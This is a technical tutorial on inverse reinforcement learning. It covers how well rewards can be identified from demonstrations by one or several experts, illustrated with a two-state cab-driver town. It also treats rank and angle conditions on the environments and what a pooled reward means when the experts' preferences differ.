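# Pooling demonstrations from several experts who may not share one reward

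## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why one expert leaves it open

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem has roots in control theory and economics. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a cost function from a controller's optimal choices, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

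In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. They fitted what they called the drivers' "collective utility function", a single set of weights on road type, speed, lanes and turns. Suppose an analyst obtains similar traces from a second city and wants to combine the two into one account of what drivers want, perhaps to forecast how they will respond to a toll or a closed bridge. A log of past routes is not enough for that, because drivers will change their routes while their preferences presumably stay the same.

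Demonstrations from different places can be pooled or kept separate. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Google's engineers divided a worldwide road network of about 200 million states into regions and trained a separate reward for each, mainly to make the computation feasible, though the split also lets each region have its own routing preferences. Exact matches with drivers' real routes rose by 15.9% compared with hand-designed costs, but the worldwide comparison didn't include a single pooled reward, so it doesn't show how much the regional split contributed. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route and activity choice, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) find that evidence for transfer between road networks remains limited.

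### A model of the driver

By the convention of the field, the person or agent whose behaviour supplies the data is the "expert", skilled or not. The expert is at each moment in a state s, such as a stretch of road, and picks an action a, such as a turn. The dynamics T(s'|s,a) are the probabilities with which that action leads to each next state s'. The reward r(s,a) is a number for each state and action. A discount factor γ, from 0 up to 1, sets how much the expert cares about later reward, and the expert tries to make the expected value of

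r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

as large as possible. A policy π(a|s) is the probability that the expert picks a in s.

An expert who maximised this sum without fail would hardly ever vary, and real drivers do vary. The usual remedy is the soft-optimal policy, under which better actions are more likely but not certain. Three equations define it:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

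π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

The first line sums over next states and the second over actions. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the soft policy afterwards, and V(s), the value function, is the value of being in s. The temperature λ controls how random the expert's choices are. When λ is near zero, the expert almost always takes the best action, and as λ grows, the choices approach an even split. Economists derive the same equations by assuming that the expert does maximise, but that the rewards contain random shocks the observer cannot see.

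Doubling both λ and every reward does not change the policy, so behaviour alone cannot determine the scale of the rewards. Cao and colleagues assume λ is known, and the single-expert result below depends on that assumption.

### What one driver's record leaves free

Take the logarithm of the third equation, multiply by λ and substitute the definition of Q. The result is λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s') − V(s). Moving the value terms to the other side, and writing v for V, gives the reward:

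r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s')

With enough data, an observer can estimate π by counting choices and T by counting where the choices led, but no amount of data determines v. Cao and colleagues proved that, for any function v, the reward on the left produces exactly the observed policy and has v as its value function.

We first substitute this reward and the candidate value function v, which gives Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The second equation then gives v(s) again, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. We still have to show that no other value function fits the same reward. Let g(s) be the true value function minus v(s). Jensen's inequality implies that the smallest value of g is at least γ times itself, so it cannot be negative, and that the largest is at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. Therefore g is zero everywhere, and v is the true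 value function.

Counting gives the same answer. A reward function consists of |S| × |A| numbers, one for each state and action. The policy supplies |S| × (|A| − 1) independent ones, since the last probability in each state follows from the others. That leaves |S| numbers free, one per state. One of them is harmless. Raising v by c everywhere adds (1 − γ)c to every reward and changes no choice, and for that reason the best result one can hope for is a reward identified up to a constant. (In a problem that ends on arrival even a constant matters, since it changes the appeal of long trips.)

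The remaining freedom is the shaping ambiguity, which means that reward can be moved between a state and its successors without changing what the expert does. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) describes this as raising the reward in the current period and lowering it in the next.

Even in a town with two states, different rewards can produce the same behaviour. A cab is in either the centre or the suburb, and its driver either stays or moves. Moving always takes the cab to the other place. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and suppose the driver stays 80% of the time in the centre and 50% of the time in the suburb. The table gives three rewards that produce exactly this behaviour. Each comes from a different choice of v, written with the value for the centre first.

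| State and action | Observed probability | Reward with v = (0, 0) | Reward with v = (2, 0) | Reward with v = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.78 | −0.22 |
| Centre, move | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.39 | −2.61 |
| Suburb, stay | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Suburb, move | 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.69 | 1.31 |

Under v = (2, 0), the driver earns more in the centre whatever the action. Under v = (0, 2), the driver earns more in the suburb, and leaving the centre is expensive. As long as nothing in the town changes, this difference does not affect the predicted behaviour. But if the driver is making one last choice before going off shift, nothing afterwards counts and γ falls to 0. The three rewards then predict a move from the suburb with probability 0.50, 0.27 and 0.73. An analyst using the reward to forecast behaviour under new conditions has three forecasts and no reason in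 the data to prefer one.

Practical methods still have to return a single reward, and a common first step is to restrict the candidates. Ziebart and colleagues described each stretch of road by features and took the reward to be a weighted sum of them. Their map of Pittsburgh had more than 900,000 possible transitions at intersections, and the restriction cut the unknowns to 22 weights. Their method, maximum entropy IRL, gives each route a probability proportional to exp(θ·F), where θ holds the weights and F the feature totals along the route. This matches soft-optimal choice at each step if every move has a certain outcome and there is no discounting. When a driver's choice probabilities are multiplied along a route, the value terms cancel in pairs, and only the total reward and a normalising term remain.

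Fitting θ is a matter of climbing the likelihood, whose slope has a simple form:

average feature totals in the demonstrations − feature totals expected under the model

The climb ends where the two match, which is why the method is called feature matching. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that, with unlimited data, a closely related fit that allows for chance in the dynamics is equivalent to choosing the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. If the dynamics are deterministic, the equivalence also holds for finite samples.

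For the Pittsburgh cabs, the most likely route under the fitted weights shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that assumed the fastest route. Matching features also guarantees that, in the environment where the data were collected, the fitted policy does as well as the expert under the expert's own weights, whatever these are. It does not guarantee that the fitted weights are the expert's. A flexible enough reward can account for all six explanations that Tran and colleagues suggest for a traveller's detour around a tolled road: dislike of the price, a school deadline, no access to a vehicle, ignorance of the road, a gap in the GPS record, and congestion caused by other travellers.

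### The expert who never errs

Much of the literature assumes instead that the expert always takes a best action. The data then determine less about the reward, because they show which action is best in each state the expert visits but not how much worse the alternatives are. This work therefore studies the feasible reward set, which contains all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as the "entire set of objectives that the expert may be optimizing". A wider version also includes rewards under which the behaviour falls short of optimal by no more than a stated amount.

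In the notation used so far, the members of the set for an optimal expert are

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') − A(s,a)

where A(s,a) is zero for actions the expert takes and any number from zero upwards for the rest. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a corresponding decomposition for problems with a fixed end. The shaping terms are the same as before. What has gone is λ log π(a|s), a known number for every action, and in its place stands an unknown gap for every action the expert avoids.

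If v is constant and all the gaps are zero, the reward is constant. Every way of behaving is then equally good, so this reward belongs to the feasible reward set of any optimal expert. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that a solver may return it unless some further criterion excludes it. The cab driver's behaviour above does rule it out, because a soft-optimal driver with a constant reward would stay half of the time everywhere, and this one stays in the centre 80% of the time. A noisy expert reveals more than a perfect one because the noise depends on the reward. The further apart two alternatives are in value, the more often the expert chooses the better one, so the choice frequencies measure the difference.

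### Two reasons to add a second expert

So far we have treated the policy as known in every state, but real drivers never enter some streets. The states and actions that the demonstrations visit are their coverage. Where a soft-optimal expert never goes, log π(a|s) is missing for every action, so the demonstrations don't constrain the reward there at all. Gaps in coverage do at least as much harm if the expert is optimal. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) considers the rewards that remain feasible no matter what the expert would have done in the unseen states. If the data miss at least one state at each stage of the problem, only "almost-constant" rewards remain, because a reward is feasible for every possible choice in a state only if it makes all the choices there equally good.

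More experts can fill such gaps, and this is the coverage gain. Kim and colleagues give a condition that guarantees it. They scale the rewards so that none is negative and they sum to one. The experts so far have visited Z state-action pairs, and a new expert spends a share α of its (discounted) time on other pairs. If the new expert's average reward is within a known ε of the best attainable, and ε is smaller than α/Z, the feasible reward set strictly shrinks.

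For example, suppose a reward pays 1/Z on each of the Z pairs already visited and nothing elsewhere. The earlier experts collect the maximum at every step, so their demonstrations cannot exclude it. The newcomer spends a fraction α of the time on new pairs and so forgoes an average of α/Z per step. This is more than ε, so the newcomer's demonstrations exclude the reward. With 100 visited pairs and a newcomer who spends a fifth of the time on new ones, ε has to be below 0.002. That is a fifth of the maximum reward per step, which is 0.01.

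Better coverage does not reduce the shaping ambiguity. A second driver in the same town, with the same reward, temperature and discount factor, has the same soft-optimal policy as the first. Demonstrations from a thousand such drivers would make the estimate of π very accurate but would not constrain v any further.

A second driver who faces different dynamics, or who discounts the future differently, can rule out rewards that the first leaves open. Each expert's behaviour is compatible with a family of shaped rewards, and the families differ because T or γ differs. A false reward remains possible only if it belongs to both families. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that identification is impossible if some non-trivial shaping in one environment and some shaping in the other lead to the same altered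 reward. Cao and colleagues show that if no such pair exists, two experts with the same reward identify it up to a constant, and Rolland and colleagues express this requirement as a computable rank condition. This identification gain does not require any new states. In the two-state town, a second driver with the same reward and γ = 0 who leaves the suburb 27% of the time eliminates two of the three rewards in the table, although the first driver had already visited both places.

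The analyst with data from two cities hopes for both gains. The second city has kinds of road that the first lacks, and it connects familiar kinds of road differently. Because the cities have no streets in common, the analyst must describe streets in shared terms, such as their features, before a reward can be the same in both places. Both gains also depend on the shared-reward assumption, that all the experts maximise the same reward function and differ only in dynamics or discount factor. Under that assumption, one driver's choices on unfamiliar roads are evidence about another driver's preferences, and the analyst may set two expressions for r equal and solve for v. What happens to each gain if the drivers in the second city want something different?

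## What several experts reveal when they share one reward

Suppose first that the drivers in both cities share one reward. A system of linear equations then determines how much observing both groups helps identify that reward. An analyst who knows the dynamics and discount factors can work out, before collecting any demonstrations, whether two environments differ enough to help.

### Setting two formulas equal

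Let two experts share the reward r and the temperature λ, and let them act in environments with the same states and actions. The single-expert formula applies to each of them, with a separate value function for each:

r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s')

r(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s')

The left sides are equal, so the right sides are too. Collecting the unknown values on one side gives

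[v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s')] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s')] = λ log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s))

The right side comes from the experts' choice frequencies. The left side contains 2|S| unknowns, one value per state for each expert. Each state-action pair gives one equation, for a total of |S| × |A|.

Rolland and colleagues put these equations in matrix form. Each action a has a band of |S| rows,

[ I − γ₁T₁ₐ , −(I − γ₂T₂ₐ) ]

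where I is the identity matrix and T₁ₐ holds the probabilities of getting from each state to each other state when the first expert takes action a. Their theorem is that the two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the whole matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank is the number of independent equations, so the theorem requires one fewer than there are unknowns.

The system is one equation short because the equations leave undetermined a constant added to every reward, which is harmless. If v₁ equals c/(1 − γ₁) in every state and v₂ equals c/(1 − γ₂), both brackets equal c and the left side is zero. Adding these amounts to the values therefore satisfies the same equations and only adds c to every reward. When the rank is 2|S| − 1, only changes of this form satisfy the equations. The equations then determine v₁ up to a constant, and the single-expert formula turns v₁ into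 r.

If the rank is lower, some other pair of changes also cannot be detected, however much data we collect from these two experts. Neither change in that pair can be constant across states, because a constant v₁ would force v₂ to be constant too, in the ratio just given. The pair therefore changes the reward by more than a constant.

Cao and colleagues describe two environments that pass this test as value-distinguishing. The idea of observing behaviour in several environments predates both papers. Amin and Singh showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that if a learner can choose any environment, the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

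The policies appear only on the right side of the equations, so the rank depends on the dynamics and discount factors alone. To recover the reward, Rolland and colleagues solve for the values by least squares and substitute them into the formula. A third expert adds |S| unknowns and |S| × |A| equations, which raises the required rank to 3|S| − 1.

Rolland and colleagues point out that one person can count as several experts if their surroundings change and they adapt while their reward stays the same. Cao and colleagues prove a related result for an expert with a deadline. A driver with ten minutes left chooses differently from one with five hours left, and this change in behaviour can identify the reward up to a constant. Their proof requires a known reward at the end, a sufficient variety of routes, and a way to reach every state in the same number of steps. The shared-reward assumption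 is easier to defend for data from one person than for data from strangers in two cities, though a person's preferences can also change during a shift.

### The two-state town, solved

The town from the last section is small enough to solve by hand. Call its two places A and B. As before, moves always succeed and the temperature is 1. To keep the number of unknowns down, suppose that whatever staying pays over moving in A, moving pays over staying in B:

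p = r(A,stay) − r(A,move) = −[r(B,stay) − r(B,move)]

q = r(A,stay) − r(B,stay)

Staying in A and moving from B both take the driver to A next, so p is a bonus for heading to A from either place. The remainder, q − p, is a bonus for being in A now.

Let D = V(A) − V(B), and let x be the log-odds of staying in A, that is, the logarithm of the probability of staying divided by the probability of moving. Under the soft-optimal policy the log-odds are the difference between the two Q-values:

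x = Q(A,stay) − Q(A,move) = p + γD

The same subtraction in B gives −p − γD, which is −x. A driver who stays in A 60% of the time therefore stays in B 40% of the time.

We still need D. The policy equation implies V(s) = Q(s,stay) − log π(stay|s) in both places. Subtracting B's version from A's gives

D = q + γD − log(π(stay|A)/π(stay|B))

The probability of staying in B equals the probability of moving in A, so the last logarithm is x. Replacing x by p + γD leaves D = q − p. This makes sense, because either place is one certain move from the other, and the only lasting advantage of being in A is the bonus for being there now. Therefore

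x = (1 − γ)p + γq

Suppose a driver with γ = 0.2 stays in A 59.9% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.4. Infinitely many rewards satisfy the resulting equation, 0.8p + 0.2q = 0.4. The table lists four of them and, for each, how often drivers with three different discount factors would stay in A.

| p | q | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 59.9% | 73.1% | 85.8% |
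| 0.4 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 59.9% | 56.2% | 51.2% |
| 1 | −2 | 59.9% | 37.8% | 15.4% |

A second driver with γ = 0.5 stays 73.1% of the time, so the log-odds of staying are 1, which gives the equation 0.5p + 0.5q = 1. This equation alone also has infinitely many solutions, such as p = 2 and q = 0. Together the two equations have one solution, p = 0 and q = 2. Each action in A has a reward 2 higher than each action in B, and the forecast is that a driver with γ = 0.9 stays 85.8% of the time.

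The mirror-image assumption only shortened the arithmetic. Without it, the reward has three unknown differences. The matrix for these two discount factors has rank 3, which is 2|S| − 1, so the drivers would still identify the reward. However, the calculation assumes that both discount factors are known.

### Discount factors, features and the weather

The two drivers in the town faced the same dynamics and differed only in how they discounted the future. Rolland and colleagues give a simpler test for this case. It subtracts the transition matrix of every other action from that of one chosen action and stacks the differences. The experts' behavior determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank |S| − 1.

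To see why this is enough, consider a shaping term that both experts' environments allow. It satisfies v₁ − v₂ = Tₐ(γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂) for every action a. Subtracting the equation for one action from the equation for another gives

(Tₐ − T_b)(γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂) = 0

If the stack has rank |S| − 1, only constants satisfy all these equations, so γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ is a constant. Then v₁ − v₂ is a constant too, and since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, both v₁ and v₂ are constant. In the town, subtracting "move" from "stay" gives the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which have rank 1, as required.

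The test requires that actions lead to sufficiently different places, while the discount factors only need to differ. Cao and colleagues arrived at the same condition on actions for a single expert whose reward depends only on the state. In the town, such a reward has p = 0, so the first driver's equation alone gives q = 2.

Prior knowledge of this kind can replace a second expert only if it is correct. Suppose the true values are p = 0.5 and q = 0. The first driver again stays in A 59.9% of the time, so an analyst who assumes p = 0 still reports q = 2, even though staying gives the same reward in both places.

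A more common restriction is that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, as in the Pittsburgh model. Rolland and colleagues add the d weights to the unknowns, along with equations that require the reward to be such a sum. A false reward now remains possible only if the shaping that produces it is also a weighted sum of the features, and little shaping meets this condition when there are few features. If the features can add up to a constant reward, the experts identify the reward up to a constant when the enlarged matrix has rank 2|S| + d − 1. If they cannot, a rank of 2|S| + d is enough to identify the reward exactly.

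The analyst with two cities, who already has to work with features, can set the weighted features equal to the single-expert formula for each city, using separate values for each city but the same weights for both. The shared-reward assumption then includes the assumption that a feature such as "motorway" matters equally to drivers in both cities.

Some parts of a reward remain hidden however many experts there are. Rolland and colleagues consider an exogenous variable, one whose next value depends only on its present value and not on the expert's actions. For a cab driver, the weather is such a variable. If every reward is 5 higher on rainy days, the driver's choices stay the same, because the driver cannot affect the rain and so expects the same total addition however they drive. This is true of every expert, including those in cities with different climates. If the variable has k values,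 at least k constants in the reward remain undetermined, instead of one.

An analyst therefore cannot learn from route choices how much drivers dislike rain itself, but can learn whether rain makes them prefer the tunnel to the bridge, because that preference affects their choices. The missing constants also don't affect forecasts for a new place, as long as drivers there can't influence the weather either. For such cases, Rolland and colleagues provide a weaker condition that guarantees correct behaviour in a given new environment without full identification.

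### Experiments with simulated experts

Rolland and colleagues checked these results on simulated problems. The first set had 18 states, 5 actions, and random dynamics and rewards. The matrix had the required rank, 2 × 18 − 1 = 35, for all 100 random seeds, so environments with no special structure seem to satisfy the rank condition easily.

The second problem was a grid of 100 squares on which the expert moved up, down, left or right. With probability α, the move went to a random neighbouring square instead of the intended one. Each square had its own reward, and three of the four directions carried penalties of 10, 20 or 30. Two experts with the same discount factor, γ = 0.9, were enough to identify the reward up to a constant when one faced α = 0.4 and the other α = 0.2. Two experts with the same α and different discount factors were also enough.

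In a third test, the researchers added wind, which pushes the expert one extra square in a random direction. Wind is exogenous, and as the theory predicts, no number of experts was enough to identify the reward. When the experts faced different wind patterns, each one up to the fourth added information, and any beyond that added none.

Their example from economics is a standard model of a firm that decides each period how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and a productivity shock that the firm cannot influence. With 20 levels of each there are 400 states, so identifying the reward up to a constant requires a matrix of rank 799. Two environments that differed in the volatility of the shock gave a rank of only 552.

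The shock's twenty levels account for only 19 of the actual shortfall of 247. The rest is probably because investment changes the firm's capital in exactly the same way in both environments, so the second expert reveals little that the first had not. The researchers then required the reward to be a weighted sum of three features: the firm's output, its capital after depreciation, and its investment. The enlarged matrix had rank 803, equal to 2 × 400 + 3, and the method recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly.

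All these experts were simulated and given the same reward, and the method received their exact policies and discount factors. The experiments therefore confirm the algebra and show which kinds of environment satisfy the rank condition, but they provide no evidence that real people share a reward. Rolland and colleagues extend the theorem to other smooth models of noisy choice, but not to experts who always take the best action or who depart from it only in occasional random slips.

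### How different the environments must be

Rank is an all-or-nothing measure. Two drivers with discount factors of 0.49 and 0.50 satisfy the condition just as well as two with 0.2 and 0.5, but they are far less useful once the data contain errors. In the town, subtracting one driver's equation from the other's gives

q − p = (x₂ − x₁)/(γ₂ − γ₁)

Discount factors of 0.2 and 0.5 multiply an error in the log-odds by about 3, and discount factors of 0.49 and 0.50 multiply it by 100. With a thousand recorded choices from each driver, the standard error of q − p, whose true value is 2, is about 0.3 in the first case and about 10 in the second.

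Errors in the dynamics create a similar problem. An analyst who estimates T from data will almost always get a matrix with the highest possible rank, because small random errors break any exact dependence between equations. The test can then succeed when the true matrix would fail it. Rolland and colleagues therefore replace the rank with the second-smallest singular value σ of the estimated matrix. This measures how strongly the equations react to the least visible change in the values, apart from the harmless constant. If the error in each transition matrix is at most ε (in the spectral norm, which is the most that the error can stretch a vector of length one), the true matrix satisfies the rank condition whenever

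σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂)

In the town, the right side equals ε when the larger discount factor is 0.5. The value of σ is 0.28 for discount factors of 0.2 and 0.5, and 0.009 for 0.49 and 0.50. The number of observations needed grows as 1/ε², so certifying the second pair would take about a thousand times as many as the first.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example of how badly a reward can go wrong even when the rank condition holds. The example has two states, with a true reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. In one expert's environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the other's, they have a slight effect, of size β, in only one state. The rank condition holds for every β above zero.

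Suppose an algorithm returns the true reward with its sign reversed. The first expert is optimal for this reward, and the second falls short by an amount proportional to β, so when β is small, a finite set of demonstrations will give little evidence against the reversed reward. In a new environment where actions do matter, a policy trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.81 under the true reward, compared with the 10 that staying in the better state forever would earn.

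Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank with an angle. A reward function over states and actions is a point in a space of |S| × |A| dimensions, and the shaping terms of one environment form an |S|-dimensional subspace. With two experts, the reward is determined only up to the directions their subspaces share. Both subspaces contain the constant rewards, so the first angle between them is always zero. The second principal angle, θ, measures how close the subspaces come to sharing another direction, and the rank condition is equivalent to θ > 0.

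If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the recovered reward, a policy trained on that reward in any environment falls short under the true reward by at most

ε̂ / (C sin²(θ/2))

where C depends on the temperature, the size of the rewards, the discount factor and how often the experts visit each state. The proof is geometric. Near-optimality for one expert places the recovered reward in a band around that expert's family of shaped rewards. Two bands that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small region, and two that are nearly parallel overlap in a long one. The same geometry applies when discount factors differ. In the town θ is about 15 degrees for discount factors of 0.2 and 0.5, and about half a degree for 0.49 and 0.50, and the bound for the second pair is looser by a factor of roughly a thousand from the angle alone.

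The bound is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for deciding how much data to collect. For the soft-optimal policy, 1/C contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)λ)), where R is the largest reward. When R = λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is almost 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large, and they present the result as a worst-case guarantee that later work may improve.

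Their simulations support the role of the angle θ. Two experts acted on a windy grid, each facing wind of the same strength from a different direction. The researchers varied that strength and used between a thousand and a million demonstrations. As the wind got stronger, the two environments differed more, θ increased, and the recovered rewards came closer to the true one. These rewards also worked better under wind from a third direction and on a windless grid whose controls had been switched around.

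Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that a reward learned from a single expert transfers, with limited error, to environments whose shaping subspace is close to that of the expert's environment. An analyst who only wants forecasts for a city much like the first may therefore not need a second expert. A second set of demonstrations becomes more useful as the target city differs more from the first.

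Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to any number of environments and to rewards that are weighted sums of features. For each environment, they work out which directions in the space of weights affect the expert's behaviour and how strongly. Learning a direction with a weak effect takes many demonstrations, and a direction with no effect stays unknown however many there are. Shaping produces directions with no effect, as do features that occur only in states the expert cannot reach. Measuring the strength of these effects puts the identification gain and part of the coverage gain on one scale.

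Experiments on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions tested how much the choice of environments matters. Each method received 100 demonstrations in total, so using several environments did not provide more data. Spreading the demonstrations over the ten available environments brought a large benefit when all ten differed from one another to a similar degree, but none when they all revealed the same things about the reward. The worst shortfall over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.18 for a reward learned in one environment and 0.03 for a reward learned from an even spread over ten.

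In a third kind of collection, some environments were much alike and others were isolated. The even spread reduced the shortfall there only from 0.24 to 0.20, while choosing the environments adaptively reduced it to 0.13. These simulated experts, like the ones on the windy grid, all had the same reward.

Villin and colleagues divide the possible error in a new environment into two terms. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from directions that matter in the new environment but that none of the observed environments reveal, so more demonstrations in those same environments do not reduce it. For example, if neither of the analyst's two cities has a toll road, a million more trips in them will not show how drivers in a third city weigh a toll against ten minutes of their time.

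## What a single pooled reward means when the experts disagree

Suppose the two drivers from the last section no longer want the same thing. The patient driver, with γ = 0.5, still gets 2 more from being in A than from being in B, and stays in A 73.1% of the time. The impatient driver, with γ = 0.2, now gets 2 more from being in B. For this driver p = 0 and q = −2, so the log-odds of staying in A are 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4, and the driver stays there 40.1% of the time.

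An analyst who doesn't know about the change has two staying rates and two discount factors, makes the shared-reward assumption, and writes down the same kind of equations as before:

0.8p + 0.2q = −0.4

0.5p + 0.5q = 1

They have exactly one solution, p = −1.33 and q = 3.33. This is the pooled reward, the single reward function that best fits all the demonstrations together, and it reproduces both drivers' behaviour exactly.

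Neither driver's own reward resembles the pooled one. Each driver's reward is the same for both actions, but the pooled reward for heading for A is 1.33 lower than for heading for B. The pooled reward also favours being in A by 3.33, which is more than the patient driver does, while the impatient driver prefers B. If two people with the same reward behave differently in the same town, only their discount factors can explain it. Here the impatient driver leans towards B and the patient one towards A, so a shared reward must penalise heading for A and strongly reward being there.

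For a driver with γ = 0.9, the pooled reward predicts staying in A 94.6% of the time. The impatient driver's own reward predicts 14.2% and the patient driver's 85.8%, so the pooled forecast is not even between the two. To see why, let both drivers care only about where they are, with preferences for A of q₁ (impatient) and q₂ (patient). Solving the equations gives

p = (q₁ − q₂)/3 and q = (4q₂ − q₁)/3

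The impatient driver's preference enters the pooled q with a negative weight. The table keeps q₂ at 2 and varies q₁.

| q₁ | Impatient driver stays in A | Pooled p | Pooled q | Pooled forecast, γ = 0.9 | Forecast from q₁ alone, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 0 | 2 | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| 1 | 55.0% | −0.33 | 2.33 | 88.8% | 71.1% |
| 0 | 50.0% | −0.67 | 2.67 | 91.2% | 50.0% |
| −2 | 40.1% | −1.33 | 3.33 | 94.6% | 14.2% |

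The pooled reward favours A more as the impatient driver likes it less. Similar discount factors make this worse. With discount factors of 0.49 and 0.50, the same two drivers produce a pooled reward of p = −98 and q = 100. Such a narrow gap magnifies both disagreement and sampling error, and more data reduces only the sampling error.

### Why the answer is unique anyway

The analyst cannot use the rank condition to detect disagreement among the drivers, because the rank does not depend on their choices. Uniqueness means that at most one shared reward could produce the observed choices, and there may be none.

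In the town, the log-odds are given by x = p + γ(q − p), which is a straight line in γ, and each driver contributes one point. A line passes through any two points with different γ, whether or not the drivers share a reward. Dropping the mirror-image assumption hardly helps. It gives four equations, but only three are independent, so the choices have to pass just one check. The sum of the log-odds of staying over the two places must be the same for both drivers. Here both sums are zero, so the check passes.

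*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, gives a similar warning about a different assumption. Economists often make the reward unique by assuming that they know its value for one action in every state. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. The shared-reward assumption can fail in the same way, and so can methods that intersect the experts' feasible reward sets. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), additional experts can shrink the set of compatible rewards considerably, but a small set, like a good fit, is not evidence that the experts share a reward.

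A maximum-likelihood fit with known discount factors returns the same pooled reward, because that reward already fits the demonstrations exactly. Extra trips by one driver would not move the pooled reward towards that driver's preference.

Suppose the analyst instead assumes p = 0, which is true of both drivers. No single value of q then fits both staying rates. With equally many recorded choices from each driver, the most likely value is 1.37. At that value, the impatient driver would stay in A 57% of the time (the true figure is 40%) and the patient one 66% (the true figure is 73%). The estimate lies between the drivers' true values of −2 and 2, but closer to 2, because the patient driver's choices respond more strongly to q and so have more influence on the estimate. If both drivers had γ = 0.5, the estimate would be 0, the reward of someone who does not care where they are. The same disagreement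 can therefore appear as indifference or as an exaggerated preference, depending on the discount factors and on what the analyst allows the reward to contain.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that in general no method can find one reward that represents both drivers, because their discount factors differ. The proof builds on a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If a group's preferences satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its value for a plan is a weighted sum of the members' values. If the group must also stick to its plans, its discount factor has to equal every member's.

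Pitis illustrates the problem with a person choosing each day between play, which gives a reward of 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, which gives 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing today and working ever after is worth 3.20, while working from the start is worth 3.00 and playing forever is worth 1.00. So the person plays today and plans to work tomorrow. The same comparison holds tomorrow, so the person ends up playing forever. If the discount factors are equal, this problem does not arise, and a weighted sum of the members' rewards can serve as the group's reward.

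### Experts who differ only by noise

Pooling is easier to defend when the experts act under the same conditions and their disagreements are small and random. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, study this case. All the experts (the "teachers" of the title) have the same dynamics and discount factor, and each always takes the best action for their own reward. The rewards are weighted sums of d known features, and expert i has the weights

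wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ

where w* is a common vector and ηᵢ is noise, drawn independently for each expert. The analyst sees one trajectory from each expert and looks for a policy that earns a high reward under w*. This is a more modest aim than recovering the reward itself.

We need a reason to judge a policy by the common vector w*. Noothigattu and colleagues, who have in mind an AI system that learns a society's values, borrow an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. Speakers of a language share a grammar but make slips when tired or distracted, and people may likewise share moral rules that they follow imperfectly. On this reading, w* is what the experts really value, and the noise is error.

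Their first result concerns feature matching, the property of maximum entropy IRL that the first section described. Write μ(π) for the expected discounted feature totals of a policy π. Because rewards are linear in the features, the policy earns w*·μ(π) under the common weights w*. If we draw one expert at random and copy that expert throughout, the expected feature totals are the average of all the experts' totals. A policy that matches this average therefore earns the same under w* as a randomly chosen expert does on average.

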